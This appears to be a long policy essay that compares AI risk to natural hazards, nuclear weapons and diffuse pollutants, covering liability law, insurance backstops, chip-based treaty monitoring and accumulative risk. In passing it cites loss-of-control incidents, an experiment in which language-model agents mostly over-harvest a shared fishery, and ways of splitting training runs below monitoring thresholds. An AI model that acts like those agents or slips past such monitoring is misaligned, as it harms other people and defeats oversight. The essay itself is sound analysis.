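An AI developer could hardly use the act-of-God defence in court, because a model isn't a natural event and developers publish warnings about what their own models might do. If the comparison weakens liability, it probably does so in politics, by making harm from AI look like bad luck.

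*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and others in and around the administration want to rely on existing liability law instead of new safety rules. On October 9, 2026, a White House task force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm, but it didn't specify the consequences of refusing. Lawyers doubt that existing law is strong enough. Few precedents establish how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the business that deploys its model. Victims of an AI accident may therefore end up paying for their own losses, as flood victims often do, though the reason would be unsettled law rather than a view of AI as a force of nature.

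Monitoring a fixed hazard means giving early warning and tracking the effects. Seismometers can give a city a few seconds' warning of an earthquake, and hospitals can report an unusual cluster of illness. The nearest equivalent for AI is a record of incidents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) proposes an American database with two tracks. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots already report near misses, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The database would help only if somebody acted on the reports. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, points out that California, New York and the EU now require incident reports, but that the US has no federal plan for what to do when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

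### Resilience and emergency plans for AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to the disaster formula. The paper is about how society can reduce harm while "holding fixed" which AI capabilities exist and how they spread. Its main argument is that as a given capability gets cheaper, more groups can afford it, and regulators will find it harder to control them all. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company, Mosaic, offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. Bernardi and colleagues compare their approach with climate policy, where governments cut emissions but also adapt to the warming that happens anyway.

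Bernardi and colleagues describe harm as a sequence of development, diffusion, use, initial harm and wider impact, and they look for measures at the last three stages. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write convincing emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into revealing secrets. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, train people to recognise such emails, and keep false documents on its servers so that stolen files are less useful. Governments can also threaten the criminal with prison, which has no counterpart in earthquake policy. Bernardi and colleagues therefore take the developer's behaviour as given but try to influence the user's, and they want adaptation to complement controls on developers, not to replace them.

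The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts, sorts resilience measures by whether they help a society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. Measures against AI-enabled cyberattacks include stronger login checks, networks that operators can split to isolate an infection, offline backups, and incident reports that others can learn from. Most come from experience with older dangers, and there is little evidence on how well they work against AI. There is also little funding. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants for protecting societal systems, while private investors put $33.9 billion into generative AI in 2024. The largest pledge, $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation, is for several causes, including AI resilience.

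A government would want to know where it is weak before spending more. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, adapt disaster researchers' indicators to measure a country's vulnerability, its capacity to cope in the immediate aftermath, and its capacity to adapt over the longer term. Some of the suggested indicators are rough, such as the number of users of the programming site GitHub as a proxy for the supply of cybersecurity professionals. In a trial on Australia, they found room for improvement in medical stockpiles and in the screening of purchases that could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon. They couldn't tell whether Australia was resilient enough overall, because nobody has defined how much resilience is enough.

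China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025). A standards committee has since applied the four phases of Chinese emergency law to generative AI: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

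Zhang and colleagues use this system to argue for regulating the source of the hazard, which an earthquake plan could never do. They say they are more interested in fire-resistant building codes than in fire escapes. They want regulators to make developers test models for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to the safeguards they will adopt if a model crosses a threshold. A government can evidently classify AI as a disaster risk and still regulate its developers.

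American proposals are similarly mixed. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) borrow from counter-terrorism and pandemic planning to suggest how federal agencies could detect and prepare for urgent AI threats. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also want better protection for model weights, the files that contain a trained model.

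### Insurance and the state

American insurers are moving away from covering AI-related damage. CSIS reports that state regulators have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude it from corporate policies. Specialist insurers sell cover for it, but only up to about $50 million per customer.

Losses from AI could all arrive at once. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million to an AI failure, and one insurer covers them all. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the standard deviation is about $10 million, so the insurer will rarely pay more than $130 million. If every firm relies on the same model and it fails for all of them at once, the average is still $100 million, but each year the insurer has a 99% chance of paying nothing and a 1% chance of owing $10 billion. CSIS likens this pattern to terrorism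 and pandemics, where insurers have wanted governments to cover the extreme losses.

CSIS proposes that Congress prepare such a backstop but wait for better data before putting it into effect. It cites an industry coalition's outline, in which private insurance would pay roughly the first $500 million and an industry-funded pool would pay the next tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that, much as in nuclear liability law. CSIS prefers this to the approach used for American terrorism insurance, which the coalition criticises as a subsidy that encourages carelessness.

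In *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose copying only the terrorism programme's yearly exercise, which produced the Atlanta car-bomb scenario. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the programme must respond, and at least 90% do. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and his co-authors concede that AI disasters might cascade in ways a single scenario can't capture, but they think the exercise is cheap enough to try.

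Others want to bring in more capital. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, which already cover some natural disasters. Investors earn interest, but if a specified disaster happens, some or all of their money goes to pay for the damage. Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, prefers a mutual insurer that would put the leading AI companies' own money at stake, enforce standards, and have the companies review each other's incidents.

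*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes making the government the insurer of last resort for losses too large for any of these schemes. Every developer would have to join and pay a fee based on its estimated risk. The estimates would come from a survey of experts, including the developers themselves, scored by a method that rewards honest answers. After human extinction, nobody would be left to collect a payout, but the fee would still encourage developers to take more care, because they could lower it by doing so.

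A fee on developers could make AI disasters rarer, whereas a higher earthquake insurance premium can lead a homeowner to strengthen a house but doesn't change how often earthquakes happen. Trout has therefore kept only the institution from earthquake insurance and dropped the assumption that the hazard is fixed.

### Danger without motives

Some people who write about AI risk also compare AI to a fire or another physical danger because nobody expects such a danger to have a motive. People who hear that an AI might turn on humanity often ask why it would hate us, and may dismiss the danger if there is no good answer.

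In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND essay, Jackson (2026) often compares AI failures to fires. A small failure might spread like an untended campfire in a dry forest, while a large one might resemble an industrial plant on fire. Jackson relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. According to Perrow, when the parts of a complex system affect each other quickly, failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw, so some accidents will happen however good the safety devices are. Jackson expects the same of AI agents connected to infrastructure. He concludes that a country that adopts AI later but handles accidents better could end up ahead of one that adopts it first.

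The comparison with fire works well for accidents but is misleading about deliberate harm, whether by criminals or by an AI system pursuing a goal. Jackson lists both as separate risks. Unlike a fire, an attacker searches for the weakest point in a network, so strengthening most of a hospital's systems may achieve very little if one of them remains easy to enter.

### Developers respond to policy

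Earthquakes don't become more frequent when a city strengthens its buildings. AI developers, however, may release models sooner once banks and hospitals are better protected, because regulators have fewer objections and lawsuits look less likely. In the example above, read the 2% as the yearly chance that a new model causes a disaster. Halving vulnerability cuts expected deaths from 100 to 50. If developers then release models twice as fast, and the chance of disaster doubles with the number of releases, the result is

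0.04 × 1,000,000 × 0.0025 = 100 a year,

and the gain has disappeared. If they release three times as fast, expected deaths rise to 150.

Suppose the release rate is proportional to *v*⁻ᵉ, where *v* is vulnerability and *e* is how strongly developers respond to changes in it. The risk is then proportional to *v*¹⁻ᵉ. If *e* is 0, developers ignore the change, and halving vulnerability halves the deaths. If *e* is 0.5, halving vulnerability leaves about 71 of the 100 deaths. If *e* is 1, the number of deaths stays the same, and if *e* is above 1, the resilience programme increases it.

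Nobody seems to have measured *e* for AI, but it is probably above zero. Bernardi and colleagues themselves say that one advantage of adaptation is that society could enjoy more of the benefits of openly released models. That is hard to reconcile with treating the spread of AI as fixed. Resilience work can also increase the hazard directly if its tools are dual-use.

However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the harm they cause. A company that pays little for harm to others has little reason to speed up when that harm becomes less likely. This suggests a value of *e* well below 1, at least for now. Stricter liability would slow developers down overall, but it would make them respond more to changes in society's vulnerability, because each improvement in society's defences would save them money.

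People respond to protection from natural hazards too. When a government builds a levee, more families may settle behind it, which increases exposure even though the river hasn't changed. Insurers have a similar problem with *moral hazard*, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. LawAI accepts that this happens but argues that insurance can still reduce harm when people were already taking too little care. Homeowners, for example, have little reason to pay for the protection that a fire-resistant house gives its neighbors, but an insurer that covers the whole street does.

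Because developers respond to policy, governments can also reduce the chance of an AI disaster, which earthquake planners cannot do for earthquakes. A rule that halves that chance saves the same 50 lives a year as halving vulnerability, and doing both would leave 25 expected deaths. People who treat AI as a natural hazard are likely to overlook this option, which seems a more serious fault in the comparison than any error in the formula.

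### Who is responsible for a disaster

Critics also object that comparing AI to storms and waves, as the image of an "AI tsunami" does, hides the people responsible. Disaster researchers reasonably reply that even natural disasters are partly the result of human choices. A hazard becomes a disaster only if it reaches people who are exposed and vulnerable, and human decisions usually help make them so. PreventionWeb lists weak governance and badly planned cities among the causes of disaster risk, and gives the example of chemical plants on flood plains.

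Nearly 1,400 people died when Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast in August 2005. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University attributes the harm to a combination of the hurricane, failed levees, hollowed-out public services and other crumbling infrastructure. Rebuilding concentrated on the levees and produced a $14.5 billion flood control system. The essay argues that this focus reflected too narrow a view of what needed fixing.

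The essay makes the same criticism of AI regulators who concentrate on testing and restricting models. For example, a chatbot's output filters may weaken over a long conversation, and some users have come to harm in ways that developers didn't anticipate. It recommends starting from the harm and working back to everything that contributed to it, with help from experts outside the companies.

This answers the objection that comparing AI to a natural hazard leaves nobody to blame, but it mostly identifies people who failed to protect the victims. That was reasonable after Katrina, because nobody had made the hurricane. AI developers did make the hazard, and a long list of other contributors gives them more people to blame. Eastland expects developers and the businesses that use their models to fight over who is responsible.

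Identifying who caused a disaster doesn't guarantee that they will pay for the damage. The US Army Corps of Engineers built floodwalls that failed in New Orleans, but in 2008 a federal judge dismissed claims over them because a 1928 law protects the government from liability for flood-control works. Residents, insurers and taxpayers bore the losses. If Congress gave AI developers similar immunity, victims of an AI disaster could be in the same position, even if everyone agreed on who had caused it.

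## AI compared to an engineered weapon

Unlike an earthquake, a weapon has to be built, so governments can try to limit who has one. People who compare AI to a weapon usually mean nuclear weapons, partly because the controls on those have mostly worked. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that only nine countries have nuclear weapons while 33 have nuclear power, and partly credits international inspection.

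### How nuclear safeguards work

A nuclear bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are very hard to make. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% of the isotope uranium-235, and raising that share takes a plant full of centrifuges. Governments license the companies and laboratories that may hold such material. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA, and to let its inspectors check the declaration. If a state breaks its agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

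Inspectors can't follow every gram, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how quickly it needs to notice. In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines a *significant quantity* as roughly the amount from which it can't rule out that someone could make a bomb. The deadline for noticing a loss depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon:

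| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from pure compounds | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Same as for plutonium | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in used fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

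The detection goals come from an older IAEA glossary and apply where the agency hasn't concluded that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. The goal for metal looks too slow, since a state could finish the weapon parts in ten days and not expect an inspector for another three weeks. The quantities are also open to argument. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, and it is already underfunded. Even the nuclear thresholds therefore depend partly on what governments are willing to pay for.

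IAEA inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements, put seals on containers and review camera footage. They look for tricks such as dummy fuel assemblies, or material borrowed from another site for the day. They don't have to prove that anyone wants a bomb, because the IAEA's definition of diversion includes removing material for "purposes unknown". After undeclared material was found in some states, the agency sought wider powers to look for hidden sites, which led to a model agreement in 1997. In 2024 the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 locations.

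All of this depends on inspectors having access. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked the next day, the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and the inspectors left. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. That is up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or about ten significant quantities, and the agency is supposed to check such a stock every month. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Iran still hadn't let inspectors back into the bombed sites, or into another enrichment plant it had declared the year before.

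### Chips, training runs and model weights

For AI, the scarce input would be advanced chips. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes treating them the way governments treat enriched uranium. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) instead compares chips, which process data, to the centrifuges that process uranium, data centres to enrichment plants, and trained models to enriched uranium. It also finds that chips have one advantage for regulators, which is that production is more concentrated at some steps. Each of the dual-use goods that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips.

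Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to inspect data centres and a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which only countries that passed inspection could buy the best chips in large numbers. American export controls already restrict chip sales to some countries, but without the inspections.

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than people. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. The treaty would let anyone carry out runs below 10²² operations, require approval and monitoring for larger ones, and ban those above 10²⁴. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model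 released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips, inspectors would have continuing access to them, and members would put sanctions on countries that refused to join.

These limits do the job of significant quantities, and it is possible to work out the detection times that would go with them. If *n* chips each perform *s* operations a second, a run of *C* operations takes

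*t* = *C* / (*n* × *s*) seconds.

An H100 performs roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second at half its peak 16-bit speed. Sixteen of them would reach 10²² operations in two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. A thousand hidden chips could finish a banned run of 10²⁴ operations in about 23 days, and ten thousand could finish it in just over two. To catch the diversion of a thousand chips before the run finished, inspectors would have to count chips about every three weeks, slightly more often than the IAEA aims to check plutonium.

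Unlike the nuclear quantities, the AI limits would have to keep falling. The uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink much from year to year, but developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same computing. If the computing needed for a given ability halved every year, the ban's threshold would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²³ after a little over three years. Sixteen exempt chips could complete a run of that size in five months, so the exemption would have to shrink as well.

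Much of the equipment for checking compliance doesn't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or restricting chips. A national regulator can already use cloud companies' billing records, and software can tell AI training from other work with 95% accuracy when nobody is trying to fool it. A treaty between rivals would need cryptographic proof of what a training run did and chips that count their own operations, and neither is ready. The chips might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely. By then the manufacturing bottleneck that makes such rules enforceable may be gone, since Ansari expects it to weaken sometime between 2032 and 2036. Ansari sets a realistic standard for these devices. A government may be able to break one, as it could an IAEA seal, but doing so should leave evidence.

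### Where the match with uranium fails

Every additional bomb needs more fissile material, but once a developer has trained an AI model, copying its weights costs almost nothing. Sastry and colleagues note that information about how to design a bomb has often not been enough to produce one. Someone who obtains a model's weights, however, doesn't have to pay for training, which is the most expensive step.

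If a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can recall them, but chip controls could still limit how many copies run at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues that a group trying to automate forbidden AI research would probably need both the weights of a capable model and chips that nobody monitors. An inspector might therefore stop it by controlling either one. Controlling chips helps against a large secret project, but much less against a criminal who needs only one copy, because running a model takes far less computing than training it.

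Chips are also harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Inspectors can spot a large data centre from its power supply or its heat, since it uses so much electricity, but developers don't have to put all their chips in one place. By 2025 startups had trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents. Ansari also cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, an open language model, could in theory have split its training into 58 runs of 10²² operations. Each run would be right at the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring.

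The most serious difference is that inspectors can't tell a harmful training run from a useful one. Shavit notes that the two need the same hardware and differ at most in their code and data. Uranium is dual-use too, but its enrichment level indicates something about its purpose. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5% or less, so a stock enriched to 60% is suspicious. A training run of 10²⁵ operations could have almost any purpose, though it is probably commercial.

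In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, warns against making the line between peaceful and military nuclear use look too natural. Röhrlich writes that most proliferation crises were disputes about where peaceful use ends, and that states adopted the controls they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable ones. This is a fair correction, so AI negotiators shouldn't give up because they have no obvious line to start from. But nuclear negotiators could at least argue over a percentage that an instrument can measure. AI negotiators can count computing operations, but that count is a much weaker measure of danger.

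### Lessons that don't require a close match

Some uses of the nuclear comparison remain valid despite these differences. Hatz sorts the 43 works in her review by the problem they address: the early development of a powerful technology, security competition between states, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The vocabulary, warnings and wider range of options she finds in them don't depend on AI behaving like uranium.

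The vocabulary helps people describe how AI differs from nuclear weapons as well as how it resembles them. Hatz reviews a model that combines the nuclear security dilemma with the economics of patent races. In that model, spending on safety can increase risk because developers may respond by deploying less mature systems sooner. A resilience programme faces the same problem if developers speed up in response to it.

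One of the warnings is about secrecy. Toby Ord's study of the Manhattan Project, as Hatz summarises it, describes how Soviet spies got past the project's security. Ord concludes that an AI project with equally tight security would still leak its main ideas, and rivals would stay close behind. A company therefore shouldn't put off safety work in the hope of doing it during a long lead at the end.

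The Baruch Plan is useful as both a warning and a source of options. It would have given an international body control of the raw materials for atomic energy and a monopoly on every dangerous nuclear activity. Hatz cites historical work arguing that such a plan was taken seriously only because the bomb had shaken governments' assumptions, and that support faded with the Cold War, excessive secrecy and worries about sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from spreading further.

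By this reasoning, a chip agreement that protects an American lead is likely to look to China much as the Baruch Plan looked to the Soviet Union. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this by putting the United States and China jointly in charge, and they accept that America would give up its lead. That makes the proposal fairer to China but probably less likely to win support in Washington.

Critics object that a general-purpose technology is not a weapon, and that no event comparable to Hiroshima has produced agreement about the danger of AI. Hatz replies that the differences can also be useful, because people can learn what not to copy by understanding why a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

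That reply works for a scholar who examines the differences. A politician who hears only that AI is like the bomb may be alarmed without learning the qualifications. The review also can't show how useful the comparison is, because Hatz included only works that drew recommendations from nuclear history, and people who found no lessons there had little reason to write about it. The critics' point is strongest against controls that reach ordinary users. It matters less for a rule that covers only the few companies able to train the largest models, because a technology with thousands of harmless uses can still need a licence for its most powerful versions.

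### Deterrence

Other proposals borrow from nuclear strategy but don't require a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues adapt mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction". Each major power could sabotage the others' AI infrastructure, so none would risk a bid for dominance through superintelligence. Hatz also cites a nearly opposite proposal, in which states threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacks their essential AI infrastructure.

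Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation for an attack that nobody could miss. Sabotage of an AI project would have to come before the rival succeeded, and the attacker would have to judge from intelligence how close the rival was. The strikes on Iran are a discouraging precedent, because they destroyed or badly damaged its existing enrichment plants but left the IAEA not knowing what had happened to the uranium. An attack on a data centre could similarly leave the attacker not knowing where the model's weights were if the developer had already copied them elsewhere, and the survivors would have a strong reason to hide the next project better.

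### Explosives, reactors and guns

American law treats liability for explosives, nuclear reactors and guns quite differently, so even if a court accepted that AI is a weapon, or at least as dangerous as one, it still wouldn't know who should pay for the harm.

American courts apply strict liability to *abnormally dangerous activities*, such as blasting rock near houses. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. Training the most advanced models might qualify, since very few companies do it, but asking a chatbot for help with an email clearly wouldn't. Strict liability would therefore depend largely on whether a court attributed the harm to training the model, releasing it or using it.

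For reactors, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes in the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the law encouraged private investment by limiting what a plant's owner could owe after an accident. The owner buys $500 million of private insurance. If damage exceeds that, every large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025). With 95 reactors, the two layers come to

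$0.5 billion + 95 × $0.158 billion ≈ $15.5 billion.

The NRC's total is more than $16 billion, apparently because it adds a surcharge for legal costs. The insurance covers suppliers as well as the operator, so victims don't have to work out which contractor was at fault. If damages exceed the pool, victims depend on Congress for more money.

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explicitly compares AI to nuclear reactors rather than nuclear weapons. Reactors are civilian machines that private companies run for profit, so this comparison avoids some of the critics' objections. The paper notes that a nuclear operator can be liable for harm that outsiders cause if its security was inadequate, and argues that AI companies should likewise stay responsible when others misuse their systems.

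By contrast, the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most lawsuits against gun manufacturers and dealers over crimes that other people commit with their guns. Exceptions include suits over defective guns and suits against sellers who knowingly break sales or marketing laws. In June 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously held that the Act barred a suit in which Mexico blamed American gun makers for supplying drug cartels.

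If thieves stole a model's weights and used them to shut down a hospital, the developer's liability would depend on which hazard the law compared AI to. If the law treated the developer like a reactor operator, the developer would pay, up to a cap, when its security had been poor. If the law treated training like blasting, the developer might pay even if its security had been excellent, though courts often hesitate to impose liability when a deliberate crime comes between the activity and the harm. If the law treated the developer like a gun maker, the patients could usually sue only the thieves, who probably have no money. A developer's lawyer could therefore argue for immunity by calling AI a weapon, even though people who call it that generally want stricter rules.

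### Harms larger than a firm's assets

Even strict liability stops working properly when a company can't pay. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss to society is

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion.

If the developer is worth $100 billion, that is the most it can lose, so its own expected loss is at most

0.001 × $100 billion = $100 million.

A test that removed the whole risk for $300 million would be worth far more to society than it cost, but the company would lose money by paying for it. In practice, the gap between society's interest and the company's would be larger, because the company's value would probably collapse after the disaster, leaving less to compensate the victims.

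Negligence can do slightly better than strict liability here. Suppose a precaution costs $80 million and halves the risk. Under strict liability, it saves the company only $50 million, half of its expected loss, so the company skips it. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so taking the precaution saves it the full $100 million and is worth the cost. This works only if the court can tell what reasonable care would have been, and the company would still skip the $300 million test.

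A cap like the one for reactors would weaken the incentive. With a limit of $16 billion, the expected payment would fall from $100 million to $16 million, and insurers and competitors would cover most of that. Kierans and colleagues acknowledge that a cap doesn't limit the risk of harm, but think offering one could persuade AI companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. Preventing accidents would then depend almost entirely on those standards.

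One proposed remedy is to make developers insure themselves. According to the text on OpenJurist, the law requires operators of large reactors to carry the "maximum amount of liability insurance available from private sources" and to join the shared pool. For AI, the private maximum would currently be about $50 million, judging by the limit CSIS reports for specialist policies. A company worth $100 billion could pay that from its own funds, so the requirement would hardly change its behaviour. It would matter more for small developers, who might otherwise be unable to pay damages, but it could also drive some of them out of the market. A pool is more promising. If ten developers each pledged $10 billion, victims could collect up to $100 billion, a tenth of the loss, even if the company at fault was worthless. Each developer would also have reason to worry about the others' safety.

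Another idea is to charge companies heavily for accidents that came close to being much worse. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when a developer causes a modest harm in a way that also risked one too large to compensate. The extra award would stand in for the lawsuit that nobody could collect on after the catastrophe. In the example, the company's expected payments fall short of society's expected loss by $900 million. If there is a 1% chance of a smaller, warning accident, the court would have to add

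$900 million / 0.01 = $90 billion

to its damages. If the chance were 10%, $9 billion would be enough. The method therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than disasters and come from the same cause.

An award of that size would face legal obstacles in the United States. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards more than nine times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. For a warning accident that did $10 million of harm, that suggests a limit of around $90 million, a thousandth of what the calculation requires. No one would have grounds to sue over a near miss that hurt nobody. A legislature could use fines to avoid some of these limits, but companies would then have a strong reason to hide the incidents that regulators most want them to report. The court or agency would also have to estimate how likely the disaster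 had been. This raises the reference class problem again, and the $90 billion award would depend on the estimate.

Charging a risk-based fee in advance, as in Trout's proposal for government insurance, avoids some of this. A company worth $100 billion can pay $1 billion beforehand, although it could never pay $1 trillion afterwards. But the fee again depends on an estimate of the risk. A $1 billion fee is right for a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, but ten times too high if the true chance is 0.01% and ten times too low if it is 1%. A government that doesn't trust any estimate enough to set a fee can instead require particular safeguards before training or release, and send inspectors to check them.

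## AI compared to a diffuse pollutant

People who compare AI to a diffuse pollutant expect much of its harm to resemble the harm from car exhaust. Millions of drivers each add a little exhaust to a city's air, and no single car makes anybody ill. The damage builds up over years, and a resident who develops asthma can't tell whose exhaust caused it, or whether exhaust caused it at all. Licences and inspections are better suited to a danger that comes from a few identifiable companies.

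Suppose 1,000 publishers use AI to write news, and each adds 0.02 percentage points to the share of stories that are false. A regulator who looked at any one publisher would find nothing worth stopping, yet together they add 20 points. The publishers also have little reason to stop on their own. If careless AI articles save one of them $100,000 a year and cost a million readers 50 cents each, the harm is five times the saving, but no reader will sue over 50 cents.

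### Harms that build up

The usual example of AI as a diffuse pollutant is its effect on public information. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, reports that the linguist Emily Bender has compared AI text to an oil spill into the information ecosystem. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, explain that false text has become very cheap to produce, while readers, platforms and public institutions bear the costs of checking it and of acting on errors. Competition doesn't solve this, because nearly all generative AI systems sometimes make things up.

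Text can do damage without being false. Georgetown Law's *Generative AI's Other Environmental Problem* notes that AI makes individual scientists more productive but reduces the diversity of what science produces. Each scientist has a good reason to use it, and nobody has misbehaved. This loss of diversity therefore resembles pollution more closely than propaganda does, because propagandists intend the harm.

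There is less evidence on lost skills. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres started using AI for other patients. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A hospital also bears some of this harm itself. The harm is an externality mainly when someone else relies on the lost skill, such as a doctor's next employer.

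Many AI agents can also produce a bad result together even when each does its own job. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, uses the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 as a precedent. American share indices fell and rebounded in less than half an hour, and almost $1 trillion of market value disappeared during the fall. One large sell order had set off further selling by high-frequency trading programs. Traders had been handing more of the market over to such programs for years before the crash.

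In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) tested how language models manage a shared resource. In one version, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to the original 100. They can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the lake recovers to only 80 tons after one month and 40 after two, and they empty it in the third. Most of the models took too much, and even the best kept the resource going in fewer than 54% of runs. Newer models may cooperate better, but an agent that works for one owner will still have a reason to take more than its share, however capable it is.

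Running AI also causes literal pollution. Data centres use electricity and cause emissions, which utilities and regulators already know how to measure. In Ohio, large data centres must pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, even if they use less, so that households don't pay for idle equipment. Virginia's lawmakers have approved a tax on data centres' electricity use. Faivre and Cen list these effects separately from misinformation, and the two need separate rules, because a tax on electricity would hardly affect propaganda, which takes very little power to write, but could be expensive for a laboratory that uses AI to design drugs.

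### Accumulative risk

Some researchers think small harms from AI could add up to a catastrophe. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes this accumulative route from a decisive one, in which an extremely powerful AI causes an abrupt disaster. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions weaken markets, governments and public trust until a shock they could once have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but together change the climate.

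The paper illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040. Fakes have polluted public information so badly that rational debate is almost impossible. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and attackers use networks of hijacked household devices against power grids. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, since a government that nobody trusts will struggle to respond to mass unemployment or a blackout. The thought experiment can make the route easier to imagine, but it doesn't show how probable it is. Kasirzadeh also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, which is what a regulator would most want to know.

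*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how people could lose influence more slowly, without a final shock. Governments and companies have had to pay attention to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does more of the work, that need weakens, even if each decision to replace a person makes sense to whoever makes it. The paper traces the concern back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that such a decline might take a long time but that near-term choices could determine whether it happens.

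### Limits on the total

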